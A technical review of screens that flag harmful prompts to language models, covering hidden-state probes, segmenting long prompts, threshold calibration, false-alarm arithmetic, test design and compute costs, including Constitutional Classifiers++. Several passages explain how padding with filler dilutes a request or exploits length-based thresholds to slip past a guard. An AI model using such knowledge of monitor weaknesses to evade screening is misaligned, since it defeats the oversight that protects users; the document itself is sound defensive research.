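kNNGuard is a screen that compares last-token states without training a probe. It stores the states of 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts. For each new prompt, it finds the 13 stored states closest to the new one and computes the share that came from rejected prompts, giving closer states more weight. It repeats this in nine layers and combines the results. A second part of the system makes a similar comparison with a small sentence-embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning but reads only the first 256 tokens.

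In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) tested kNNGuard with two small language models on Aegis 2.0, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. The part that uses hidden states had an average AUROC of 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens, 0.682 on prompts of 257 to 1,000 tokens, and 0.554 on longer ones, which is close to chance.

Ronchetti attributes the drop in this part to two causes. First, last-token states shift as prompts get longer, so a long prompt's state matches stored states from short prompts poorly, whether or not the prompt is harmful. Second, one state has to summarise thousands of tokens, so any harmful passage has less effect on it.

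| Version | AUROC on prompts over 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Stored states from short prompts | 0.554 |
| Stored states from short and long prompts together | 0.672 |
| Separate stored states for long prompts | 0.722 |
| Separate stored states, plus readings every 256 tokens | 0.828 |

The separate set also holds 50 prompts of each kind, all over 512 tokens long, and the software chooses a set by counting the new prompt's tokens. This change alone recovered most of the loss, which suggests that much of the problem came from a mismatch in length rather than missing information. An operator who trains an ordinary probe on short prompts could have the same problem.

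The last version reads the state at tokens 256, 512, 768 and so on, as well as at the end, and averages the two highest scores. This takes only one run because, with causal attention, the state at token 512 is the same as if the prompt stopped there. Each reading can also draw on everything before it, which isn't possible when segments are run separately.

The average has the same drawback as He and colleagues' method when the request comes at the end, because only the final reading can reflect that request. If that reading is 0.9 and the next highest is 0.1, the average is 0.5. Taking the maximum avoids this, and in Ronchetti's test it lowered the AUROC only slightly, from 0.828 to 0.815.

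But these long prompts are not much like padded jailbreaks. When Ronchetti scored the first, middle and last 256 tokens separately with the sentence-embedding model, all three gave similar AUROCs of 0.827, 0.834 and 0.808 on one of the two sets of prompts. Measurements of the end of a prompt alone are rare, but this one mainly shows that the harmful material ran through the whole text. With suitable stored examples, the embedding model reached 0.894 from the first 256 tokens, better than any version that used hidden states, which it could not have done if the harmful requests had come after pages of filler.

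Ronchetti also tried kNNGuard on prompts containing a source passage, a question and an answer, where the screen had to decide whether the passage supported the answer. On those over 1,000 tokens, adding the earlier readings lowered the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.562. The answer came last, so the earlier states could not reflect it. Similarly, when a prompt ends with "Now fill in the blanks in the text above," only a state after that instruction can combine it with the damaged recipe. This is a good reason to keep the final reading, whatever else the screen pools.

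### Entropy across the prompt

Another approach is to track the model's uncertainty from token to token. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) took states from intermediate layers of three open models and converted each into probabilities for the next token. They computed the entropy of those probabilities at each position and measured whether it tended to rise or fall over the prompt.

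One of their measures, Kendall's τ, is the number of pairs of positions in which entropy rises minus the number in which it falls, divided by the total number of pairs. For entropies of 5.0, 4.2, 4.5 and 3.1, entropy rises in one pair and falls in five, so τ is −4 / 6, or −0.67. Reversing the order changes τ to 0.67. The mean is 4.2 in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two orders.

The entropy trend, τ, was more consistent across models than mean entropy. In a comparison of one harmful and one harmless collection, mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.669 for Llama, 0.889 for Qwen and 0.617 for Gemma, while τ stayed between 0.793 and 0.826. A simpler measure, the share of steps that go in the expected direction, averaged 0.941 for Llama and Qwen over six such comparisons, but 0.759 for Gemma. Entropy fell for harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen but rose in Gemma, so an operator needs labelled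 examples to learn which direction to expect from a given model.

The signal was strongest in layers somewhat past the middle. In Gemma, the AUROC for τ fell from 0.796 in that range to 0.458 in the final layer. A screen that reads only the final layer can therefore miss a signal that was clear in earlier layers.

The method failed when the harmless prompts came from JailbreakBench, where they are close in style to harmful requests. The average AUROC for the share of steps was 0.348 for Llama, 0.347 for Qwen and 0.436 for Gemma. These are below 0.5, so the harmless prompts usually scored as more suspicious than the harmful ones. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the trend reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful, and they present it as a diagnostic.

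A trend over the whole prompt is also a poor way to find a padded request, because the result would depend almost entirely on the filler. In a 4,000-token prompt that ends with the eight-token jam request, fewer than 0.5% of the pairs that τ compares include a token from the request.

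## Setting the threshold and testing the screen

A threshold that works on short prompts can wrongly block a large share of long ones, because a long prompt creates more chances for a false alarm. The operator therefore has to choose the threshold using prompts of realistic length and test the screen on long harmless prompts as well as padded attacks.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose the guard model wrongly flags a harmless segment with probability α, and the screen blocks a prompt if the guard model flags any of its segments. If the mistakes are independent, a harmless prompt gets through all *N* segments with probability (1 − α)^*N*, so the false positive rate for the whole prompt is

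1 − (1 − α)^*N*

With α = 0.1%, the rate grows as follows.

| Segments | False positive rate for the prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 6.2% |
| 256 | 22.6% |

A trailing window is one segment, however long the prompt is. If the operator scores both the window and the whole prompt, and each check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, the two together wrongly flag at most 0.2%. This is an advantage over scoring every segment, where the number of checks grows with the length of the prompt.

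The formula usually overstates how many harmless prompts are flagged, because mistakes tend to cluster. Overlapping segments share text, and all the segments of a document share a subject and a style. In 10,000 harmless prompts of 16 segments each, a guard model that wrongly flags 0.1% of segments makes 160 mistakes. If those mistakes fall at random, they affect about 159 prompts, or 1.6%. If they fall eight to a prompt, because a crime novel that triggers the guard model once tends to trigger it again, they affect only 20 prompts, or 0.2%.

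Whatever the pattern, if every segment has the same rate α, the rate for the prompt is at least α and at most *N* × α. For 16 segments at 0.1%, the prompt's rate is between 0.1% and 1.6%. An operator can't tell from the segment rate alone where in this range the prompt's rate will fall.

### Rates measured on long harmless text

Chen and colleagues split long texts into segments and measured false alarms as well as recall. The table compares the average false-alarm rate of six guard models, using 512-word segments, with the rate the formula predicts from the false-alarm rate for a single segment.

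| Length in words | Segments | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 1,024 | 2 | 26.4% | 16.6% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 70.7% | 22.2% |
| 16,384 | 32 | 99.3% | 29.7% |
| 32,768 | 64 | Almost 100% | 34.9% |

The measured rate rose far more slowly than the formula predicts, but clustering is only part of the reason. The harmless samples came from safety test sets, which include many suspicious-looking prompts, and each sample took up only one or two segments. The other segments held Wikipedia text that several guard models had already passed as safe. A false positive rate of about 0.4% on each of those filler segments would account for the whole rise from 14.2% to 34.9%. Nobody filters the documents that users paste, so the rate could rise faster in practice.

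Shorter segments produced many more false alarms. At 32,768 words, the false alarm rate was 34.9% with 512-word segments and about 75% with 64-word segments. Their F1 scores were almost the same, 77.5 and 76.1, because the shorter segments also caught more of the harmful samples. An operator who compared only F1 would miss the difference in false alarms.

The complete procedure, which chooses a segment size by length, raised the average false positive rate on held-out texts from 16.9% to 29.4%. Sharpening attention raised it less, to 21.9%. These increases show that part of the gain in recall came from flagging more texts overall, including harmless ones. The figures don't predict the rate on ordinary traffic, because they include answers as well as prompts and many of the harmless samples were difficult.

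Some of the most relevant results have no false positive rate. Segmenting raised average recall by 16 points on NINJA, a set of padded jailbreaks, but the set contains only attacks, so it can't be used to measure false positives. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports a false positive rate, but for ordinary public test sets rather than long prompts scored in overlapping windows.

Kramár and colleagues compared short and long harmless prompts more cleanly in their work on probes for Gemini. They built the long prompts by adding public code to coding requests from the short test set, so the main difference was the added text.

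| Classifier | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe, switched to maximum scores | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Probe trained on maximum scores, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% |

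The last probe adds up 20 maximum scores, each taken over the whole prompt. On short prompts it looked about as safe to use as the linear probe above it, but it flagged four out of five long ones. The plain attention probe had no false alarms on long prompts but missed most of the long attacks.

### Calibrating on whole prompts

An operator can calibrate the threshold on whole prompts instead of relying on the formula. The operator first gathers a large collection of harmless prompts that resemble real traffic. The software then runs each one through the complete screen, with the same segments, overlap and templates as in normal use, and records the prompt's highest segment score. These scores already reflect any clustering of mistakes.

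The operator next sorts the prompts into length bands, such as up to 1,000 tokens, 1,001 to 8,000, and over 8,000. If a band has 20,000 harmless prompts and the operator can accept a false positive rate of 0.1%, the screen may flag 20 of them, so the operator sets the threshold just above the 21st highest score. The operator then has to check the rate on a second collection of prompts, because the threshold was fitted to the first.

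Setting a separate threshold for each length band can help an attacker who adds filler, even if the filler doesn't lower the request's score. Long prompts contain more segments and tend to have higher maximum scores, so their threshold is usually higher. If the threshold is 0.7 for short prompts and 0.9 for long ones, a jam request that scores 0.8 is blocked on its own but gets through after 20 pages of travel writing.

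An operator can limit this by giving the trailing window its own threshold. The window is always a single segment, so there is less need to raise its threshold as prompts get longer. The operator should still check the threshold on long prompts, which may end differently from short ones.

A threshold chosen for one kind of text may also work poorly on another. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested a linear probe that reads Llama 3.1 8B's state at the last token of the user's message, and found that the best threshold varied widely between datasets. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 reduced the false positive rate on harmless prompts from 6.8% to 3.7%, but it also reduced recall on jailbreaks from 71.2% to 59.5%.

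The operator also has to decide how many more false alarms to accept for each extra detection. Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the lowest weighted average of their error rates. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50 and missed attacks a weight of 5, because attacks are rare. In a simplified case with one set of ordinary prompts and one set of attacks, catching another 5% of the attacks justifies flagging at most another 0.5% of the ordinary prompts.

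### When harmful prompts are rare

Even with a very low false positive rate, most of a screen's flags can be false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are harmful. A screen with 80% recall catches 80 of them. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless prompts. Of the roughly 1,080 flags, 80 are correct, which is a precision of 7.4%.

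In general, if *r* is the recall, *f* the false positive rate and *q* the share of prompts that are harmful,

precision = *rq* / (*rq* + *f*(1 − *q*))

The table keeps recall at 80% and changes only the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 80 | 100 | 44.4% |
| 0.1% | 80 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 1.6% | 80 | 15,998 | 0.5% |

The last row shows the result if the operator scores 16 independent segments per prompt, each with a 0.1% false positive rate. Improving recall does little for precision. Even perfect recall would raise the 7.4% precision only to 9.1%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 13.8%.

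Most test sets contain a much larger share of harmful prompts than real traffic does. In Chen and colleagues' main benchmark, 58% of the texts were harmful, and the segmenting procedure had a precision of about 80%. Its false positive rate was 29.4%, which would mean about 294,000 false alarms on a million real prompts. The actual number would probably be lower, because real traffic contains fewer suspicious-looking prompts than a safety test set, but precision and F1 measured on a test set still don't apply to a service with a different share of attacks.

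The weights chosen for Gemini count the false alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate, so catching another 5% of attacks justifies up to another 0.5% of false alarms. Because attacks are so rare on this imagined service, that means 5 more attacks stopped and about 5,000 more harmless prompts flagged. Even with the heavier weight on false alarms, the screen could still flag about 1,000 harmless prompts for each extra attack it stops. That may be reasonable if a flag leads to a second check, but it is hard to defend if every flag is a refusal.

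### Harmless prompts most at risk

*HaloGuard 1.0* distinguishes two kinds of false positive. A boundary false positive is a legitimate prompt close to a forbidden subject, such as a question about treating an eating disorder. A baseline false positive is an everyday prompt with no such connection, which the guard model flags because of odd formatting, an aggressive tone or an innocent use of an alarming word.

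Scoring segments separately makes both kinds more likely, because a segment can leave out the part of the prompt that explains it.

| Harmless prompt | What a single segment may show |
|---|---|
| A victim quotes threatening messages and asks how to report them | Only the threats |
| An engineer pastes a security log and asks what happened | An attacker's commands |
| A novelist asks for comments on a chapter about a poisoning | A character explaining the poison |
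| A moderator pastes 200 comments and asks which break the rules | Several abusive comments in a row |
| A user describes a frozen computer program, then asks, "How do I kill it?" | Only the question |

A trailing window has the most trouble with the last example. It handles the first four better if the user's question is at the end and the window is long enough to include some of the explanation. If the quotation is long, a short window may contain little else.

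Kramár and colleagues tested their classifiers on harmless security prompts that resembled attacks, such as questions about how a well-known data breach happened and requests to check code for weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 14.1% of these prompts, compared with 0.3% of ordinary short prompts. The attention probe with a ten-token window flagged 6.7% of the security prompts and 0.7% of the ordinary ones. The linear probe with a moving average flagged 75.4% of harmless security conversations that ran over several messages.

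The team accepted more errors of this kind and gave them a weight of only 2 when comparing classifiers. That makes sense for a general chatbot, where few users ask about security. A company whose customers are security engineers would need a much higher weight, because they routinely ask such questions.

### Blocking or checking again

The operator can block every flagged prompt or hold it for a second check of the whole text. Blocking every flagged prompt in the million-prompt example stops 80 attacks and turns away about 1,000 innocent users.

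Suppose instead that a second classifier reads each flagged prompt in full, confirms 90% of the attacks and clears 95% of the false alarms. The service then blocks 72 attacks and 50 harmless prompts. Precision rises from 7.4% to 59%, while overall recall falls from 80% to 72%. The second classifier can't recover attacks that the screen missed, so the operator may want to lower the screen's threshold to send more prompts to the second classifier.

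A full-context check is especially useful when a segment looks harmful only because it was cut off from the rest of the prompt. The check can connect the poisoning scene with the request for comments on the chapter, or "How do I kill it?" with the frozen program. But it also has to process all the filler, which may dilute a real attack enough that the check clears it. Giving it both the complete prompt and the flagged segment on its own should help, though this combination seems to be untested.

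The operator can treat flags differently. Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds, so that prompts with very low scores pass, those with very high scores count as attacks, and the rest go to a larger model. *HaloGuard 1.0* also suggests deciding by subject. An application might block a high-scoring request for help with hacking but send a doubtful request for medical or legal advice to a person.

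Zenity Labs, the security company behind Fomin's research, says in *Looking Inside* that its probe's false positive rates of 6.8% and 3.7% are too high to use it alone. The company recommends using the probe as one part of a larger system.

### Building the test

One way to test a screen for padded prompts is to start with a grid of prompt lengths, request positions and filler types. The values below are one possible choice.

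| Variable | Values |
|---|---|
| Length | 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens |
| Position of the request | Start, middle, end, across a segment boundary |
| Filler | Conversation, source code, documents, repeated characters |

This gives 64 combinations, or cells. Putting the same 50 harmful requests into every cell produces 3,200 prompts, and any difference between cells then comes from the padding, not the choice of requests. The team should also score each request without padding, because a guard model that misses the request alone will probably miss the padded version too.

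For a trailing window, the positions near its edge matter most, so the test should include requests just inside the window, half inside it and just outside it. The team can then score every prompt as a whole, with the trailing window alone, and with both, which would directly measure what the window adds.

The next step is to give every harmful request a harmless twin that uses similar words. For "Give me a recipe for plum jam," the twin could be "What does the law require on a plum jam label?" The twin goes into the same filler at the same position. If the screen flags both, it is probably reacting to the words "plum jam" or to the padding rather than to what the user wants.

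*HaloGuard 1.0* used twins like these to train its guard model. It kept each pair, with every translation and disguised version, in the same part of the data. Otherwise the model could be trained on a harmful prompt and tested on its twin, and it might recognise the subject without having learned to judge intent.

The test set's labels also need checking. When HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors, they blamed wrong labels for 77% of the missed harmful prompts but only 3% of the false alarms. One prompt labelled harmful was "Tell me a joke about men". The developers had an interest in the outcome and judged by their own rules, but some of the labels are clearly wrong.

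After that, the team should keep some types of filler out of training and calibration entirely and use them only for testing. For example, it could train and set thresholds on conversations and code, then test on documents and server logs. If all the padded attacks in training used encyclopaedia articles and all the long harmless prompts used code, a probe could score well by learning to block encyclopaedia articles.

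Fomin measured this effect on 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. The probe's AUROC was 0.996 when it was trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when Fomin left one dataset at a time out of training and tested on that one. The drop was similar or larger with three other language models.

False alarms rose sharply on some of the unseen datasets. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron's business emails when its training data included other Enron emails and 17.4% when it didn't, although the two figures come from different samples. Most of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so the probe could get the label right just by recognising the source. A separate classifier identified the source dataset from the same model states 89.1% of the time. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

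The team also needs to count unreadable verdicts separately, because their effect depends on how the application handles them. Suppose a guard model passes 950 of 1,000 harmless prompts, flags 20 and returns unreadable verdicts for 30. The false positive rate is 2% if the application lets the unreadable cases through and 5% if it blocks them. If the team reports only one of these rates, the operator may not realize that they still have to choose between the two policies.

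In their tests, Chen and colleagues counted unreadable outputs as errors, which probably explains most of WildGuard's apparent false alarms at 32,000 words. Timeouts, errors and skipped checks also need separate counts so that they aren't mistaken for real verdicts.

Finally, the results should show each cell as well as the average. A screen with recall of 95%, 90%, 90% and 5% at four positions averages 70%, but an attacker can always use the last position, where it misses 95% of jailbreaks. The smaller HaloGuard model flagged an average of 23.9% of harmless prompts in a multilingual test, but 68.5% of those in Indic languages.

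Fomin also found a case where the average false positive rate obscured a failure on one kind of text. When prompted to judge inputs as a security analyst, Llama 3.1 8B caught 93% of the instructions hidden in pasted material, with an average false positive rate of 18.9%. But it wrongly flagged 91.1% of the ordinary emails from one of the datasets, which would make this screen useless for an email assistant.

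Results for single cells are less precise than the average. If the screen catches 40 of 50 requests in a cell, its recall there is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Even if the true recall were 80% everywhere, the worst of 64 cells could easily come out around 70% by chance. The team should retest the worst cells with new requests before drawing conclusions about them. A fixed grid also can't replace tests in which attackers adapt to the screen.

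### How many harmless prompts are enough

Suppose a screen raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless prompts. Its true false positive rate could still be above zero, because a screen with a low rate often gets through 3,000 prompts without a mistake. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of no false alarms in *n* independent prompts is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If the true rate is 0.05%, the chance of a clean result on 3,000 prompts is about 22%, so a clean result would be unsurprising. At 0.1%, the chance is about 5%. By the usual 95% standard, a clean test of this size supports an upper bound of about 0.1% and can't rule out any lower rate. For a clean test of *n* prompts, the upper bound is approximately 3 / *n*.

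| Harmless prompts, no false alarms | Upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The 50 harmless twins in a single cell are enough to reveal a serious problem but too few to show that a screen is safe to use. To support a bound of 0.1% in each of three length bands, the team needs at least 3,000 harmless prompts per band, or 9,000 in all.

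A few false alarms considerably increase the number of prompts needed. One false alarm in 3,000 prompts gives an upper bound of about 0.16% on the false-alarm rate, and three give about 0.26%. Even five in 10,000, a measured rate of 0.05%, leave the bound slightly above 0.1%. A team that expects occasional false alarms should therefore plan for well over 10,000 prompts per band.

The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent and come from the same kind of traffic the screen will handle. If the team makes 3,000 prompts by combining each of 100 questions with 30 fillers, and the verdict depends mostly on the question, the upper bound is closer to 3% than to 0.1%. Similarly, 3,000 clean results on chat messages provide no bound for server logs.

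## Latency and computing cost

A screen that performs well in tests can still be too slow or too expensive to run on every prompt. The operator pays for the total computation, while the user notices the delay before the first word of the answer. A design can have a low computing cost but a long delay, or the reverse.

### Passes, tokens and attention pairs

A pass is one run of the guard model over one piece of text. The table compares four designs on a 32,000-token prompt. The first three use a 512-token window, and the last needs a guard model that can read the whole prompt at once.

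| Design | Passes | Tokens processed | Attention pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trailing window | 1 | 512 | 0.13 million |
| Non-overlapping segments | 63 | 32,000 | 8.2 million |
| Segments with half overlap | 124 | 63,488 | 16.3 million |
| Whole prompt | 1 | 32,000 | 512 million |

An attention pair is a token together with one token it can draw on, which may be itself. With causal attention, a text of *n* tokens has

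*n*(*n* + 1) / 2

pairs, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Cutting the prompt into segments removes every pair whose tokens are in different segments, which is nearly all of them.

Besides computing attention, the guard model multiplies each token's state by its weights. This takes about two operations per parameter for each token, however long the text is. Suppose a guard model has 1 billion parameters, 24 layers and 2,048 numbers in each state. Multiplying by the weights then takes about 2 billion operations per token, and each attention pair adds about 200,000 (4 × 2,048 × 24).

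On these assumptions, processing the whole prompt in one pass takes about 165 trillion operations. The 63 separate segments take 66 trillion, the 124 half-overlapping ones 130 trillion, and the trailing window 1 trillion. The overlapping segments need less computation than the single pass even though they process almost every token twice. For prompts below about 21,000 tokens, they need more, because the single pass has fewer pairs to compute and the overlap still doubles the other work.

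These counts leave out the guard model's instructions, which accompany every segment. A 200-token template adds 12,600 tokens to the 63 segments and 24,800 to the 124. If the instructions come before the user's text, the software can process them once and reuse the stored result for every segment. In *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a screening system for AI agents, a shared preamble makes up about 93% of the input tokens, so reusing it could avoid most of the computation.

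### Why short passes still have to wait

Using less computation doesn't guarantee a faster verdict, because the hardware can process only so many segments at once. Batching means running several segments through the guard model together. If a GPU (the processor that runs the model) handles *B* segments in time *t*, then *N* segments take about

⌈*N* / *B*⌉ × *t*

If a GPU processes 16 segments at a time and each batch takes 60 milliseconds, the 63 segments take four batches, or 240 milliseconds, and the 124 take eight, or 480 milliseconds. Running four GPUs in parallel cuts the delays to 60 and 120 milliseconds, but the total computation stays the same and the extra GPUs have to be free. On a busy service, the segments of one long prompt compete with other users' prompts for GPU time.

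The screen can block a prompt as soon as one segment reaches the threshold, but it can't approve a prompt until it has scored every segment. Nearly all prompts are harmless, so stopping early saves little computation overall.

A screen that waits for many passes is also more likely to be delayed by a slow one. *Persona Guardrail* sets a target of 90% of guard model calls finishing within 100 milliseconds. At between 5 and 50 requests per second, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds. If a screen sent 63 segments as separate calls, and each had an independent 10% chance of exceeding that 90% mark, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one did. An operator should therefore measure the delay for the whole prompt instead of multiplying or reusing the figure for one call.

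Khan and T (2026), in *Where in the Input Does a One-Pass Decision Encoder Look?*, timed short and long passes on Laya, a small model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Reading an 1,800-token document in 11 overlapping windows took 226 milliseconds, compared with 117 for a single call. Short passes were somewhat faster per token when they didn't overlap. A batch of eight separate 419-token texts took 206 milliseconds, while one 4,003-token text took 315. These times are rough because other jobs were using the same GPU, and Laya isn't a guard model.

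Batching helps most when each pass is small. Lenin and colleagues found that scoring the next token of 64 answers at once took only 6.7% longer than scoring it for one. The benefit is unlikely to be as large for 64 segments of 512 tokens, because each segment already gives the GPU much more to do. In Khan and T's test, a batch of eight texts took 2.4 times as long as a single text.

### Starting the answer before the verdict

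The protected model also has to process the prompt before it can write anything. If it starts only after the guard model finishes, the two delays add up. If both start together and the application holds back the answer until the guard model finishes, the user waits only for the slower one.

Suppose the 63-segment scan takes 240 milliseconds and the protected model takes 900 milliseconds to produce its first word. Running them in sequence takes 1,140 milliseconds, while running them in parallel takes 900. The scan uses the same amount of computation either way, but in parallel it doesn't delay the answer. The protected model's work on a blocked prompt is wasted, which matters little if the screen blocks one prompt in a thousand.

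If the protected model can send emails or run commands, the application must hold back those actions, as well as the model's text, until the screening verdict arrives.

*SentGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to answers, checking them sentence by sentence. The average answer has 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and each check takes 36 milliseconds, so pausing the model for every check would add 576 milliseconds. If the model keeps writing during the checks, only the last check adds delay, provided that each ten-token piece takes at least 36 milliseconds to write, which is true of models that write fewer than about 278 tokens per second.

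### Reusing work from earlier turns

In a conversation, the guard model has often already scored most of a long prompt. If the software cuts the text into segments from the beginning, the old segments keep their boundaries and scores.

If a conversation of 31,000 tokens is cut into segments from the start and the user adds 1,000 tokens, the first 60 segments don't change. The guard model only has to score tokens 30,721 to 32,000, which takes three passes instead of 63. A separate trailing window adds a fourth pass and gives the latest request a full segment. Cutting backwards from the end would also give it a full segment, but the boundaries would move with every message, making the stored scores useless.

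A guard model that reads the whole conversation can also save work. With causal attention, new text doesn't change the states of earlier tokens, so the software can store their intermediate results and process only the new message. The 1,000 new tokens form about 31.5 million attention pairs, compared with 512 million for the full prompt. But the stored results need far more memory than one score per segment. Any closing instruction from the guard model's template also has to move to the end of the extended conversation.

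A stored score is valid only for exactly the same text, guard model and policy. If the user edits an old message or the operator updates the guard model, the software has to score the affected text again.

### Paying for more accuracy

In Khan and T's test, the slower method was also more accurate. They hid a short passage at different positions in documents of 1,000 and 1,800 tokens and asked Laya a question about it.

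| What Laya read | Passes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The beginning, up to 512 tokens in all | 1 | 28% |
| The end, up to 512 tokens in all | 1 | 32% |
| Up to 2,048 tokens at once | 1 | 33% |
| Overlapping windows | 6 or 11 | 40% |

Guessing would get about 27% right, so none of these results is good. The passage was usually not at the end, so the end-only figure is limited evidence about how well a trailing window works. Reading every part of the document in short windows worked better than reading all of it at once, but took up to 11 times as many passes.

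Chen and colleagues measured the trade-off for guard models. In their full procedure, the guard model first reads the whole text. If it finds nothing, the software tries segments or sharpened attention. The table shows the number of tokens processed, relative to a single ordinary reading.

| Length in words | With segments | With sharpened attention |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.44 | 1.48 |
| 1,024 | 1.97 | 1.55 |
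| 4,096 | 2.86 | 1.65 |
| 16,384 | 2.88 | 1.74 |
| 32,768 | 2.94 | 1.76 |

On held-out texts from Chen and colleagues' main benchmark, average F1 rose from 64.9 to 82.0 with segments and to 76.4 with sharpening. They recommend sharpening when computation or delay is tightly limited, and segments when the operator can't access the guard model's internals or wants the highest recall.

Segments without overlap should add only one more reading of the text, for a total of at most 2. The rest of the 2.94 probably comes from repeating the guard model's instructions with every segment. If so, storing those instructions would remove much of that excess. Skipping the first full reading would save even more, since that reading has by far the most attention pairs. A single fixed segment size without the full reading scored almost as well.

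### Inline and later checks

*HaloGuard 1.0* proposes checking one window of each prompt inline, before the user gets an answer, and leaving the sliding-window scan mainly for later, when it can only reveal an attack after the fact. For a 10,000-token prompt, the scan's four passes process 16,144 tokens, almost four times as many as a single truncated pass.

The inline model has 0.8 billion parameters. HaloGuard's larger model, with 4 billion, can give doubtful prompts a second look. If every prompt goes through a first check that costs *c*₁, and a share *e* goes on to a second check that costs *c*₂, the average cost is

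*c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

The larger HaloGuard model has five times as many parameters as the smaller one, so it uses roughly five times as much compute per token. If the smaller model screens every prompt and 5% also need the larger one, the average compute per prompt is 1 + 0.05 × 5, or 1.25 times that of the smaller model alone, compared with roughly 5 times for running the larger model on every prompt.

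It is uncertain whether the second look would clear false alarms, because *HaloGuard 1.0* gives two false positive rates for the larger model, 3.5% in its abstract and 4.7% in its results. The smaller model's rate, 4.3%, falls between them.

If the operator runs the protected model, using a probe for the first check adds almost no computation. When Kramár and colleagues sent only the probe's doubtful cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made better predictions than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The combination could also miss fewer attacks than Flash alone while using Flash on less than 10% of prompts.

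### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of computing overhead in a working service. The original system, from Sharma and colleagues, used one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and added 23% to the computation. In January 2026, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* how they had reduced this overhead. Their systems screen for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

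The first design, an exchange classifier, scores the prompt alone, then keeps scoring the prompt and answer together as the protected model writes the answer. This can catch a request whose pieces are scattered through a long codebase, because the answer often puts them back together. It also helps detect coded answers that make sense only alongside the prompt. The exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the researchers' version of the original system, mainly because a larger model now read the answers.

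Next they added a smaller classifier that reads every exchange and sends about 10% to the larger one. The smaller classifier uses about a third as much computation, so by the formula above, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or 0.43 times what the larger one would use if it read every exchange. The smaller classifier accounts for 0.33 / 0.43, or 77%, of that, which matches the share they report. Total computation fell by a factor of 5.4, but newer models and other software improvements also contributed. The updated larger classifier alone used a third as much computation as the old one.

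That left the first stage using the most computation, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a linear probe on the protected model's own internal states. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they estimate that a probe on all 46 layers takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. An Anthropic study from 2025 had also built classifiers on a model's internal states, focusing on networks that used its last few layers. Cunningham and colleagues used simpler linear probes and found that reading all the layers worked best.

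In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier built from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score combines the two logits:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Keeping the probe's score in the final verdict helps because the probe and the other detector make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, combining them let fewer attacks through than using either alone.

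Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, scoring exchanges without blocking them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. Because the probe uses almost no compute, the formula gives an average compute of 0.055, about one eighth of the previous design's 0.43. They report the same reduction.

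| System | Computation | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Joint classifier | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Smaller classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

A serious jailbreak here is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The final system, in the last row, had one in about 198,000 attempts, but a single case is too few to show that it is the most secure of the four.

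The savings in computation are far clearer than the improvement in refusals, which depends on the baseline. The paper compares the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but its own version of the earlier system had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The probe also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

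The evidence for padded prompts is indirect. The researchers cut the exchanges in their probe comparisons to at most 20,000 tokens and didn't break down their live-traffic results by length. They measured computation but not delay. A user whose exchange goes to the second classifier may wait longer, even though screening adds very little computation on average. If long harmless prompts trigger the probe more often, the users who send them will wait most often.

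### Choosing a design

An operator can use prompt lengths and a delay budget to decide how much of each prompt to check inline:

1. Tokenize a sample of real prompts with the guard model's tokenizer and sort them by length. Khan and T recommend looking at the upper percentiles and leaving room for the guard model's instructions.
2. Time the complete screen at each length on the intended hardware, under normal load. The slowest 10% of prompts matter more than the average.
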